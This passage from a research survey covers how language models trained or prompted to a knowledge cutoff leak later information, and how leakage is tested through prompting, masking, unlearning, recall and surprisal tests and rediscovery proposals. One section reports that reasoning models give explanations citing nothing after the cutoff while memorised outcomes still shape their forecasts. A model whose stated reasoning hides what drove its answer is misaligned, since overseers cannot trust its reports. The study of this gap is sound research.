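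Models trained to reason at length did better on this last group. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70 percent of the time, compared with less than 21 percent for GPT-4o. But telling an ordinary model to think step by step can lower its score. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a selection of the same questions and counted only answers that were correct for the cutoff year. GPT-4o's score fell from 50.5 to 25.1 percent with step-by-step instructions, perhaps because the steps brought up later events.

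Asai and colleagues had more success with a shorter addition. The model first states its cutoff in one sentence, then recalls some relevant facts with their years, and then answers. This raised GPT-4o's score to 66.4 percent. On a new test of 900 historical events, the method raised Llama 3.3's score from 72.0 to 89.5 percent. That test asks whether a named event has ever occurred, and the cutoff is never later than the year of the event. The correct answer is always "no", so a model that denied everything would score 100 percent.

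A better test is whether the instruction makes a model forecast as badly as one that really doesn't know the outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 were known before any of the models' training data ended, and the outcomes of 276 only after all of it had ended. The researchers told the models to use nothing from after January 1, 2023, and measured their forecasts with the Brier score:

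Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both groups of questions, but it closed only 48 percent of the gap. It closed 91 percent on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics, probably because the training data covered political and geopolitical events much more heavily.

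Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8 percent of the explanations mentioned nothing after the cutoff. Yet the remaining gap for these models was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the others. A forecaster who remembers that a ceasefire failed can cite the rarity of ceasefires and say 4 percent, and the argument will look sound, even though someone without that memory might cite the same rarity and say 15 percent.

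The later questions may have been somewhat harder, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Li and colleagues checked this with questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before the end of DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but after the end of GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither could have seen. Human forecasters on Metaculus also scored almost the same on the two main groups of questions, at 0.232 and 0.243.

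The wording and placement of a prompted cutoff also matter. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that "use only information available before" a date works better than "assume today is" that date, and that both work better when placed before the question than after it. They also report that stronger models leak more because they have memorised more of what happened later.

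Their remedy is to train the model to check dates. GPT-5.4 wrote critiques of sample answers, pointing out which facts were too late for a given cutoff and why, and two smaller models learned to write such critiques. This cut the smaller models' leakage by 41.89 and 37.79 percentage points. Unlike permanent removal, the check can apply a different cutoff to each question. But the measure of leakage depends on what the model states. For predictions, it counts any correct answer as a leak, so it doesn't distinguish a good forecast from a remembered outcome. It would also miss a remembered outcome that only slightly changes a probability, the kind of leakage that Li and colleagues found.

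### Writing like the past

Historians may care less about forecasts than about whether a model can write as people did in a given period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A separate model then estimated the date of each continuation. The researchers compared these estimates with those for real passages, using a divergence measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical.

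GPT-4o had a divergence of 0.310 when given one sample passage and 0.350 when given twenty, so more samples did not help. Most of its continuations looked like twenty-first-century prose. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, had a divergence of 0.006. GPT-4o-mini did even better by this measure, reaching 0.002 after being fine-tuned (trained further) on about 2,000 period passages.

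Human readers were harder to convince. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again, this time on answers to questions about topics people understood differently a century ago. Expert readers then tried to pick the real period answer to each question from a set of four, the other three of which came from models. They chose the period text 56 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 percent. If the two had been indistinguishable, readers would have chosen them about equally often. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tentatively conclude that a reliable simulation may require training on period text from the start. They call this the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism, but that claim is too strong because so much later text gets into historical corpora.

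Their result for prompting is already out of date for style. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100. In the first column, a real period answer would average 90.

| Model | Written answer fits its context | Style fits the date | Reads like authentic prose |
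|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, tuned | 32.9 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 53.8 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

With only a prompt, GPT-6 Astra now matches the style of a requested year almost perfectly, but the result still reads as pastiche, with too many *thees* and *thous* and exaggeratedly pious women. Fine-tuning made GPT-4.1's prose much more convincing but made the model worse at filling in missing sentences and recalling facts. Another test compared the probabilities the open models assigned to real period answers and to wrong ones, and talkie without fine-tuning did best.

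They suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on the difference between past and present, rather than from models with no knowledge of the present. That is plausible for a museum guide or a classroom exercise. This approach doesn't help with a temporal holdout, where the model must lack the answer even if it can convincingly imitate someone who didn't know it.

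### Hiding names and dates

Masking changes the question instead of the model. A program replaces names, dates and other identifying details with placeholders such as "FIRM_1", so that the model can't link the case to its training data.

The best evidence for masking comes from a stock-trading test in *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Models in the test see only prices and figures calculated from them, and every stock symbol and date is replaced with a code, including those in tool results. When a model saw only a list of stocks and the state of its account, it traded if the symbols were real and held cash if they were codes, so its trades had come from memory.

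To test the mask, the researchers gave the disguised data to ten leading models and asked them to identify the stock and the date in 200 cases. No model's first guess at the stock was right in more than 3.0 percent of cases. Even with five guesses at the stock and a margin of seven trading days for the date, no model got both right in more than 1.5 percent of cases.

Written documents are harder to disguise because the surrounding details can reveal the company. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which a language model often reproduced past economic and financial figures almost exactly. Neither masking nor prompting the model to observe a cutoff date prevented this.

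Masking can also remove information that a forecaster would legitimately use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people. The layoff is a bad sign at a failing retailer but may be a good one at a profitable technology firm, and the two announcements look identical once the company's name and the number are masked.

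To measure the loss from masking, Wu and colleagues used transcripts of companies' calls with investors held after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, so the data could not have included the outcomes. The model used original and masked transcripts to estimate the chance that each company's credit rating would fall within a year. The estimates from the original transcripts were more accurate, and adding the estimates from the masked ones did not significantly improve them. About 41 percent of the loss arose because masking removed evidence or led the model to cite different passages, and the rest because the model interpreted the same passages differently.

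Results from masked text can be defended as cautious, because a model that still predicts well from it would probably have done better with the full text. Wu and colleagues derive this formally, assuming that the masked version contains nothing useful that the original lacks. But the argument also requires the mask to work, and the details that make a document informative are often the ones that identify it. If someone replaced "Mercury" with "Planet A" in the puzzle of Mercury's orbit, the unexplained 43 seconds of arc per century would still identify the planet, and removing that figure would leave no puzzle to solve.

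### Taking knowledge out of a model

Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as though it had never read certain text. A common method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make the unwanted text less probable. Another method, called RMU, disrupts the model's internal representations of the unwanted material. In one experiment in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), RMU lowered a model's score on questions about hazardous biology from 67.5 to 30.9 percent, while the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 59.6 to 58.4 percent. Removing everything learned after a given year is much harder, because that knowledge covers every subject rather than one.

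Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model's parameters alone and correct its output as it writes. They train one small model on the kind of text to forget and another on the kind to keep. At each word, the method adjusts the large model's probability P by comparing the two small models:

adjusted probability ∝ P × (q / p)^α

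Here q is the probability from the small model trained on the text to keep, p is the probability from the small model trained on the text to forget, and α sets the strength of the correction. The symbol ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model must predict which of two companies a firm will buy. The large model has memorized the deal and gives the real target a probability of 0.6 and the other company 0.4. The "forget" model gives the real target 0.4, and the "keep" model gives it 0.1. With α = 1, the real target gets 0.6 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.15 and the other company gets 0.4 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.6. After these values are rescaled to sum to 1, the real target's probability is 0.2, down from 0.6.

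Merchant and Levy tried this on mergers that Google's Gemma 3 had memorised. The model named the memorised targets significantly less often, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge. But the correction becomes unreliable if the small models use a different format from the large one, such as a stock symbol instead of a company name. The method also needs samples of what to forget, and the knowledge remains in the large model. If that knowledge influences a forecast in a way the small models don't capture, the correction won't remove that influence.

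Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes using unlearning to test whether a model can make discoveries. The experimenter chooses a known result, such as a theorem, and lists everything that leads to it. This list, which Yang calls the forget-closure, includes statements and paraphrases of the result, the intermediate steps that imply it, and longer chains of facts from which a model could piece it together. The experimenter removes this material from the model, checks that it is gone, and asks the model to derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools. A proof-checking program such as Lean can verify the answer. For physics, Yang suggests removing an established equation and asking the model to derive it from fundamental laws.

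The paper reports no experiment, and Yang names the main obstacles. Models can often rebuild a deleted fact from related ones. Some methods only suppress knowledge, so the right prompt brings it back. A little further training can also restore knowledge that seemed to be gone. Yang replies that the test will become stricter as unlearning improves. That is a fair point about the test's future, but until better methods exist, a success could come from leftover knowledge. A failure would also be ambiguous, because unlearning might have damaged skills that the derivation needs. Yang proposes checking the model on unrelated tests, but this would detect only general damage.

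Even with better unlearning, the experimenter would have to decide which steps count as part of the discovery and so belong in the forget-closure. They can't remove everything that implies the result, because the model can only derive it from permitted axioms that imply it. One of Yang's examples is a fast text-search method that relies on a table called the prefix function. Yang would remove all explanations of the method's prerequisites, but suggests that the model might rediscover the method by reasoning about prefix functions. Whether the model may keep that idea largely determines how hard the test is. A cutoff date leaves less to the experimenter's judgement, because it lets the model keep whatever people had written by then.

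## Testing whether a model has read later text

Builders can't be sure what their filters missed, and outsiders often can't search the corpus, but both can test the finished model. In a recall test, the tester asks the model about events after the cutoff date and counts the correct answers. In a surprisal test, the tester measures how low a probability the model assigns to descriptions of those events.

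A detailed, correct answer is good evidence that some later information reached the model, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence that none did, because models fail to recall much of their training data. Surprisal doesn't depend on the model's ability to answer questions and is measured over every word of thousands of descriptions, so it is better evidence of where most of the corpus ends. It is a poor way to detect a few stray pages of later text.

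### Questions about later events

Luo and colleagues built a recall test, HISTORY-EVENT, starting with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 in Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. They give a model a description of each event and ask it to explain what happened and in which year. They removed 196 events whose descriptions contained a year, since a model could copy it. They put the remaining 2,148 questions to a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and kept the 1,744 for which it gave the right event and year.

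Gemini also graded the historical models' answers. Under the relaxed standard, an answer counts if it adds at least one correct, specific detail to the description. Under the strict standard, it must also give the right year. The table shows the results for six models, using the tuned version where one exists. Mr. Chatterbox is a small model of Victorian English with an 1899 cutoff.

| Model | Earlier events, relaxed | Earlier events, strict | Later events, relaxed | Later events, strict |
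|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 53.3% | 34.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, large set | 20.3% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| TypewriterLM, small set | 20.5% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TypewriterLM's 0.1 percent is one event out of 1,168, probably the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919, which is the leak that the team has not yet traced.

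The test misses some later knowledge. Talkie's strict score on later events is zero, yet in an earlier run it correctly dated the New Deal to 1933, and Levine and colleagues got it to describe Roosevelt's presidency by asking a different question. TypewriterLM gave its date for the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in reply to a shorter question that asked only for the year. Gemini chose the test's events, which also favours those that are well known today. A misdated volume of mineral statistics is more likely to teach a model something obscure, which the test would leave out.

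Luo and colleagues point out that a correct answer about an earlier event can also come from a later account. Suppose a model with an 1899 cutoff describes Mendel's neglected pea experiments in detail. A recall test would count this as legitimate knowledge, but the model may well have learned about them from a twentieth-century textbook.

### What a score of zero means

TimeCapsuleLLM has the best leakage score in the table but the worst score on earlier events. It gave no strictly correct answers about the period it was built to cover. Even if its corpus contained a whole history of the twentieth century, its score on later events might still be zero.

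A rough correction is to divide a model's recall of later events by its recall of earlier ones. For TypewriterLM tuned on the large set, which Luo and colleagues call the self-instruct version, the strict scores give:

0.1% / 6.2% ≈ 1.6%

The unrounded figure is closer to 1.4 percent, because one event in 1,168 is slightly less than 0.1 percent. This suggests that the corpus covers about 16 of the 1,168 later events, although the model could report only one.

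The calculation assumes that the model recalls a later event in its corpus as easily as an earlier one. That is probably wrong, since an earlier event may appear in hundreds of books and a leaked one in a single misdated volume. If leaked events are harder to recall, the corpus covers more than 16 of them. The estimate is also very uncertain because it rests on one answer. Using the usual 95 percent interval for a count of one, the number could be from less than one to about 90.

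When a test finds no leaks, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate at which questions reveal them. If each question has a probability p of revealing a leak, the chance that none of n questions reveals one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so a tester who finds no leaks can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The rule assumes that the questions are independent and resemble a random sample. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

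Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no side effects does not show that a drug causes none, and that readers should ask how thorough the search was. In a recall test, the model's score on earlier events measures how thorough the test was. The next table applies both corrections to the models that gave no strictly correct answers about later events. The last column divides the limit on the leak rate by the model's recall of earlier events.

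| Model | Later events tested | Upper limit on leak rate | Upper limit on share of later events in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1,025 | 0.29% | 0.8% |
| GPT-1900 | 1,246 | 0.24% | 4.3% |
| TypewriterLM, small set | 1,168 | 0.26% | 7.1% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1,252 | 0.24% | no limit |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1,350 | 0.22% | no limit |

All five models scored zero and have nearly the same limit on the leak rate. But talkie's result rules out a corpus that covers more than about nine of the later events well, while Mr. Chatterbox's is compatible with a corpus that covers all of them. Even talkie's limit depends on assuming equal recall, and the Roosevelt answer shows that a different question can reveal more.

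Tests of the ChronoGPT-Instruct models, the tuned versions of ChronoGPT, have the opposite problem, because the models recall the facts well but the tests cover very few of them. In a test by He and colleagues, each of the 26 yearly models had to complete six sentences about major events. One sentence was cut off after "in response to the 2001 Enron", where the correct continuation is "scandal". The others concerned the SARS outbreak, the 2008 financial crisis, the Brexit referendum, Covid and ChatGPT. The models completed 76 of 80 sentences correctly when the event came before their cutoff and none of 76 when it came after. The test on presidents, described earlier, gave a similar result, with none of 73 answers correct for the period after the cutoff.

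The models recalled 95 percent of earlier events, which makes their failure to recall any later ones much more informative. But all 76 answers about later events come from giving the same six sentences to models that share much of their training text. The 1999 model was tested on only six later events, and six failures are compatible with a leak rate of up to 39 percent. He and colleagues accurately report finding no evidence of leakage, but that is a weaker claim than their description of the models as free of look-ahead bias.

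The test prompts can also supply later information. When the 1999 model had to name the president who took office in 2021, it answered "Obama", but it could have copied the name from the prompt, which lists the three previous presidents. A correct answer for 2025 could also have been copied, because the list includes Donald Trump for his first term.

### Surprisal before and after the cutoff

Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Average surprisal per decade rises after the 1930 cutoff, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

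Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on the HISTORY-EVENT descriptions. They put the same introductory question before each description and measured surprisal only on the description and the year. The table gives average surprisal in bits per byte for the untuned historical models and for Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff.

| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
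| talkie | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| GPT-1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Llama's ratio is of little use because only 38 of the events came after its cutoff. Its curve over the whole period is a better comparison. That curve is mostly flat and falls slightly towards the present, while the historical models' curves begin to rise around their cutoffs. Since the same descriptions don't become harder for Llama, the rise is good evidence that most of each historical corpus ends near its stated date. TimeCapsuleLLM's low ratio is not a sign of leakage, because the model predicts even earlier events poorly and so probably has less room to get worse.

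Small leaks would not show up in these averages. Suppose TypewriterLM had been trained on text about 16 of the 1,168 later events, and predicted their descriptions as well as those of earlier events. If all the descriptions were equally long, this would lower its average after the cutoff by about 0.005 bits per byte, which is too little to see on the curve.

Descriptions of later events also use different words from descriptions of earlier ones. Kocur's test, described above, reduced this problem by putting later words and words of the period into matching sentences. The largest Wieszcz-XIX model showed a gap between the two groups of words, but two modern Polish models showed no similar gap, so the later words were not simply harder to predict.

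### Adding later text on purpose

Liu also tested whether changing the corpus changes surprisal. The main test text was the annals in *Qingshi gao*, a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals cover 1645 to 1911 in chronological order, so Liu could sort 3,025 paragraphs by the date of the events they describe. The book was not in the Lüshi-1840 corpus, but many of its sources for the earlier years were.

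Some paragraphs are hard for any model to predict. Liu therefore divided each model's surprisal by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same paragraphs. The main measure compares this relative surprisal for two periods:

post/pre ratio = relative surprisal for events after 1840 / relative surprisal for events up to 1820

Lüshi-1840 had a ratio of 1.38 (1.326/0.958). Four other modern models had ratios between 0.99 and 1.01. But other models of old Chinese text also had ratios above 1, including some whose corpora did not end in 1840, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the cutoff caused the rise.

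To find out, Liu trained three smaller models, each with 294 million parameters, that differed only in their corpora. One corpus left out all books labelled as Qing, and another was the Lüshi-1840 corpus. The third added 34.3 million characters of later text to Lüshi-1840, an increase of 2.7 percent. Most of the added text was court records of the five reigns from 1821 to 1911, and the rest was 113 books that Liu had dated to 1841–1911.

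| Corpus | Post/pre ratio |
|---|---|
| Up to 1644 | 1.09 |
| Up to 1840 | 1.33 |
| Up to 1840, plus later records and books | 1.16 |

The added text removed about half of the rise. Liu also compared the last two models directly, without Qwen. Their surprisal differed by no more than 2 percent in any decade from the 1360s to the 1810s. From the 1820s, when the added records begin, the model without them had higher surprisal, by 7 percent in that decade, 9 percent in the 1830s and 10 to 20 percent from the 1840s on.

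Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain this. When Liu trained the 1840 model a second time, its ratio was again 1.33, and the two runs were within 3 percent of each other in every decade. An earlier version of the extended corpus provided another check because it had accidentally left out the records of two reigns, covering 1821 to 1861. The model trained on it was 5 to 10 percent worse from the 1820s to the 1850s and about the same in all other decades.

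The remaining rise, from 1 to 1.16, has two possible causes that Liu could not separate. The extended corpus still has less text about the later decades than about the earlier ones. Qwen may also know the late Qing better than earlier periods, which would raise the ratio for every model compared with it.

The experiment also shows that the knowledge of Lüshi-1840 becomes sparser before 1840. Its relative surprisal rose from 0.88 for the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.10 for the 1830s and 1.20 for the 1840s, with no sudden jump at 1840. Liu measured the share of six-character sequences in the test text that occur in the training text. It was 17 percent for events up to 1820, 10 percent for the 1830s and 2 to 4 percent after the 1840s.

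Liu puts the end of coverage closer to 1820. The court chronicles that supply most of the Qing material end with the reign that finished in 1820, and officials compiled the next reign's chronicle only in 1856. A corpus of text written before 1840 must exclude that later chronicle, even though the chronicle describes the 1820s and 1830s. Other corpora probably have a similar gap, since historians usually write about events some years after they happen.

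### Why a curve cannot date a model

The first Lüshi model's corpus in effect ended in 1644, and its surprisal curve jumps at that year. But the test text changes at the same point, because Liu used a different book, a history of the Ming dynasty, for the years before 1644. The jump is therefore not clear evidence that the method works.

*Qingshi gao* also has some annals for 1616 to 1643, so the two books can be compared on the same years. For those years, the model's relative surprisal was 1.04 on the Ming history and 1.27 on *Qingshi gao*. It was also about 1.27 on *Qingshi gao* after 1644, so the jump came from the change of book rather than the change of date.

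Different training histories can also produce similar curves. SikuGPT2 trained first on modern Chinese text and then on an imperial library whose first set was completed in 1782. It has no known cutoff, yet its relative surprisal also rises from the 1820s. Another model trained on the whole test text, *Qingshi gao*. It had the lowest surprisal of any model on the book, but its post/pre ratio was still 1.09, so the ratio alone would not reveal that the book was in its training data.

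Surprisal did not reveal the twentieth-century material in the first Lüshi corpus either. Only one of Liu's tests did, the list of Qing reign names described earlier. The first character of the next reign's name was the most probable continuation for the model trained on that corpus, but ranked 203rd for the model trained on the corrected corpus.

The first corpus contained very little Qing text, so the model knew little about any Qing events, before or after 1840. A few late books did not teach it enough to affect an average over thousands of paragraphs. But the reign names have a fixed order, and the later ones occurred thousands of times in the corpus. A model can probably learn such a sequence from much less text than it needs to learn the history of a reign. A tester still has to know which short sequence to try. Liu also says that none of these tests would detect the later text that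 remains in the corrected corpus.

A test can find later text only if that text would help a model pass it. Another of Liu's tests asked models to choose a person's courtesy name, the additional name that educated Chinese men took as adults, from four options. Lüshi-1840 was right for 82 percent of people who died before 1800, but only 35 percent of those born in 1840 or later. The drop is what a working cutoff would produce, but the test failed to detect later court records. Small models trained with and without those records both scored 34 percent on the later group, because court records seldom give courtesy names.

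### Effective cutoffs

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the distinction between stated and effective cutoffs in *Dated Data*. They define a model's effective cutoff for each source of text, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. To find it for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity, which rises with surprisal per token, on the opening of every version. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff.

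The lowest point was in March 2020 for models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes three copies of Wikipedia from that month. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023, but its lowest point was in mid-2019. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia pages in its training data were older versions. Many came from web crawls, and even recent crawls contain a lot of old text. Programs for removing duplicates had also missed many copies that differed only slightly.

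An early effective cutoff is not evidence against leakage. The RedPajama model matched Wikipedia from 2019 best, although its training data included pages from 2023. The method finds the version that dominates the training data, so it can miss a leak, which is usually a small amount of much later text. It also needs many dated versions of the same document, which old books rarely have.

A newer method, from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), needs only a short prompt. The researchers gave models the words "In 1960 there", varying the year from 1950 to 2050. The likely next word is "was" or "were" after a past year, and "is", "are" or "will" after a present or future year. They defined the model's current year as the first year for which the past tense became less likely than the other tenses.

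Across 13 untuned models, the estimated year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. This estimate seems to follow the amount of text written in each tense about each year. When OLMo 2 moved to a second stage of training with newer data, its estimated year moved two years later, and simple counts of phrases in the data also shifted to later years.

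Asking a model what year it is tells us much less. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave one tuned model a false current year, trying 351 different years. The model repeated the new year correctly in 94.6 percent of cases, but its choice of tense matched that year in only 1.7 percent. The tense test would therefore be a useful check on a historical model whose tuning has taught it to state a particular date. It could show that most of a supposed 1913 corpus came from the 1930s. But the test's average error of ten months is too large for checking an exact cutoff, and a few misdated volumes would hardly change the balance of tenses.

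### Why a comparison needs a control

Comparing scores before and after a cutoff has a more general problem, because a model can legitimately know more about one period than another. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half. This would have counted as leakage under the usual check, but the models probably had fresher knowledge of the situation when the outcome came soon after their cutoff.

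Zhang and Stadie also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot measure leakage. The same scores could come from a skilled model with no leakage or from a poor one that had memorised many answers. A tester needs outside information to tell the two apart, because asking more questions would not help.

If a model's training cutoff is known from other evidence, one test is to look for a sudden jump in error around that date. A jump suggests leakage, because memorised outcomes stop abruptly while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The test suits modern models better than historical ones, since the later text in a historical corpus often comes from scattered volumes written decades after the cutoff and need not produce a jump at any particular date.

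The other option is a control model that has not seen the later text but whose knowledge fades with time in the same way as the suspect model's. The tester subtracts the control's change in score from the suspect model's. To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks in one of two otherwise matching models. The methods detected the leaks, tracked the amount planted, and found nothing in the clean model. However, a control much weaker than the suspect model can make the leakage look larger than it is, because the control may benefit less from recent knowledge.

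### Leakage, inference or luck

A model can make correct statements about the future without having read later text. A model with a 1913 cutoff can work out that Halley's comet, last seen in 1910, will return around 1986. It might also predict a war between Germany and France, because many people in 1913 expected one. If it answers enough questions, some of its guesses will be right by chance.

A right answer is stronger evidence of leakage when a model that hadn't read about the event would be less likely to give it. Suppose a model that has read about an event gives the right year half the time, and a model that hasn't guesses it one time in 40. A right answer then multiplies the odds of leakage by 20. If TypewriterLM's corpus covers 1.4 percent of later events, as in the estimate above, the odds start at about 1 to 70 and rise to about 1 to 3.5, a probability of 22 percent. The right year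 alone would therefore more likely be a lucky guess than a result of leakage.

A second detail can reverse this conclusion. Suppose a model that has read about the event gives the detail half the time, and a model that is guessing gives it one time in 50. The odds then rise by another factor of 25, to a probability of 88 percent. TypewriterLM's answer about the International Labour Organization contains such a detail. According to the answer, a conference in Washington established the organisation in 1919. It was actually established by the Paris peace conference, but it held its first annual conference in Washington that October. A guess is unlikely to produce this mistake, but a model that had read about both conferences might easily confuse them.

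Asking the same question many times in different words helps to rule out luck. The years given should vary widely if the model is guessing, but stay mostly the same if it has memorised the answer. A tester can also compare the model's surprisal on events that happened with its surprisal on equally plausible events that did not. If surprisal is consistently lower for the real events, even where nothing written before the cutoff favoured them, leakage is the better explanation. It is hard, though, to choose false events that would have seemed equally plausible at the time. The model's own explanation of its answer is weaker evidence, because the model may give a sound argument for an answer it has memorised.

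The most direct evidence that a model has read later text is the training passage that taught it a later fact. Luo and colleagues found likely sources for two of TypewriterLM's leaks, both in misdated serials. Finding a passage shows that the model could have learned the fact from it, but not that it did. Failing to find one proves less, since a search may miss a passage that uses different words or contains scanning errors.

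The builder can test whether the passage mattered by removing it, retraining the model in the same way and repeating the questions. If the answer disappears, but a second model retrained with the passage still gives it, the passage was probably the cause. If the answer remains, the model may have inferred it or learned it from another passage. Oji and colleagues deleted the sentences that stated a fact and found that much of the knowledge remained, which suggests that one deletion will often not be enough.

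A model with an earlier cutoff can help distinguish between these explanations. Ranke-4B, for example, has versions with different cutoffs. If the 1913 version predicts an event of 1935 as often as a later version whose cutoff also precedes the event, the prediction probably follows from text written before 1913. If only the later version predicts it, text written between the two cutoffs may have made the event easier to foresee, or a leak may have revealed it, and the builder would still have to search for the source of the prediction.

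The computation required limits how often anyone can retrain a model. Each of Liu's small models took about four hours to train on one processor. The computation needed grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so one pass through talkie's corpus would take nearly 5,000 times as much. A builder could instead train small models with and without the suspect passage, but a small model may fail to learn the fact from that passage.

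## Rediscovery tests: could a model cut off in 1911 find general relativity?

The best-known proposal for testing scientific ability with a cutoff date comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. At the Indian Institute of Science on February 17, 2026, an interviewer asked him what would convince him that a machine had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human. He suggested training a system with a knowledge cutoff of, say, 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought AI was "still a few years away" from this, according to the institute's transcript, *Fireside Chat* (2026). Press reports place the remark at an AI summit in New Delhi the same week, and Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes him as saying that a success "would be AGI".

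According to 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, Hassabis later also proposed a 1901 cutoff, with Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity as the target. Levine and colleagues repeat the 1911 question in their report on talkie. They would also test models on inventions made after their own 1930 cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter, patented in 1935.

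A pass would be good evidence of scientific ability only under these conditions:

1. The training corpus contains neither the theory nor later text that gives it away.
2. The questions don't point to the answer.
3. The graders don't read modern physics into vague wording.
4. The model was unlikely to succeed by luck, given how many tries it had.

### What a 1911 cutoff lets in

Einstein published the starting idea of general relativity in a review article of 1907. He assumed that a person in a closed room cannot tell whether the room is at rest in a uniform gravitational field or accelerating steadily through empty space. From this assumption, called the equivalence principle, he concluded that gravity slows clocks and bends light. In his 1911 paper he calculated that starlight grazing the sun would bend by 0.83 seconds of arc, and he asked astronomers to look for the effect.

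That paper came out in September 1911, so "a cutoff of 1911" could mean two different tests. The paper is in a corpus that ends in December 1911 but not in one that ends in December 1910. Both corpora include the equivalence principle.

| Corpus ends in December | Relevant physics in print by then | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Michelson and Morley's experiment, Lorentz's contraction | energy quanta, both theories of relativity |
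| 1904 | also Planck's energy quanta, Lorentz's equations for moving systems | light quanta, both theories of relativity |
| 1910 | also light quanta, special relativity, the equivalence principle | the 1911 figure for light bending, general relativity |
| 1911 | also the 1911 figure for light bending | general relativity |

After 1911, Einstein still had to realise that gravity belongs to the geometry of space and time. He needed a mathematics of curved spaces, which his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him find, and he published a wrong set of equations in 1913 before reaching the right ones in November 1915. Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They put general relativity in the last group, for which they list no example by an AI. But Bernhard Riemann and his successors had published most of the mathematics by 1901,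 so a model with a 1911 cutoff would not have to invent it. The model would still have to work out that this mathematics describes gravity, which is hard.

The earlier cutoffs change the task. In 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists kept the ether and supposed that something hid its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shorten in the direction they move through it. A model with an 1899 cutoff would have this puzzle and several attempts to solve it, but neither of the ideas Einstein began with in his work on gravity. It would probably have to find special relativity first to reach general relativity.

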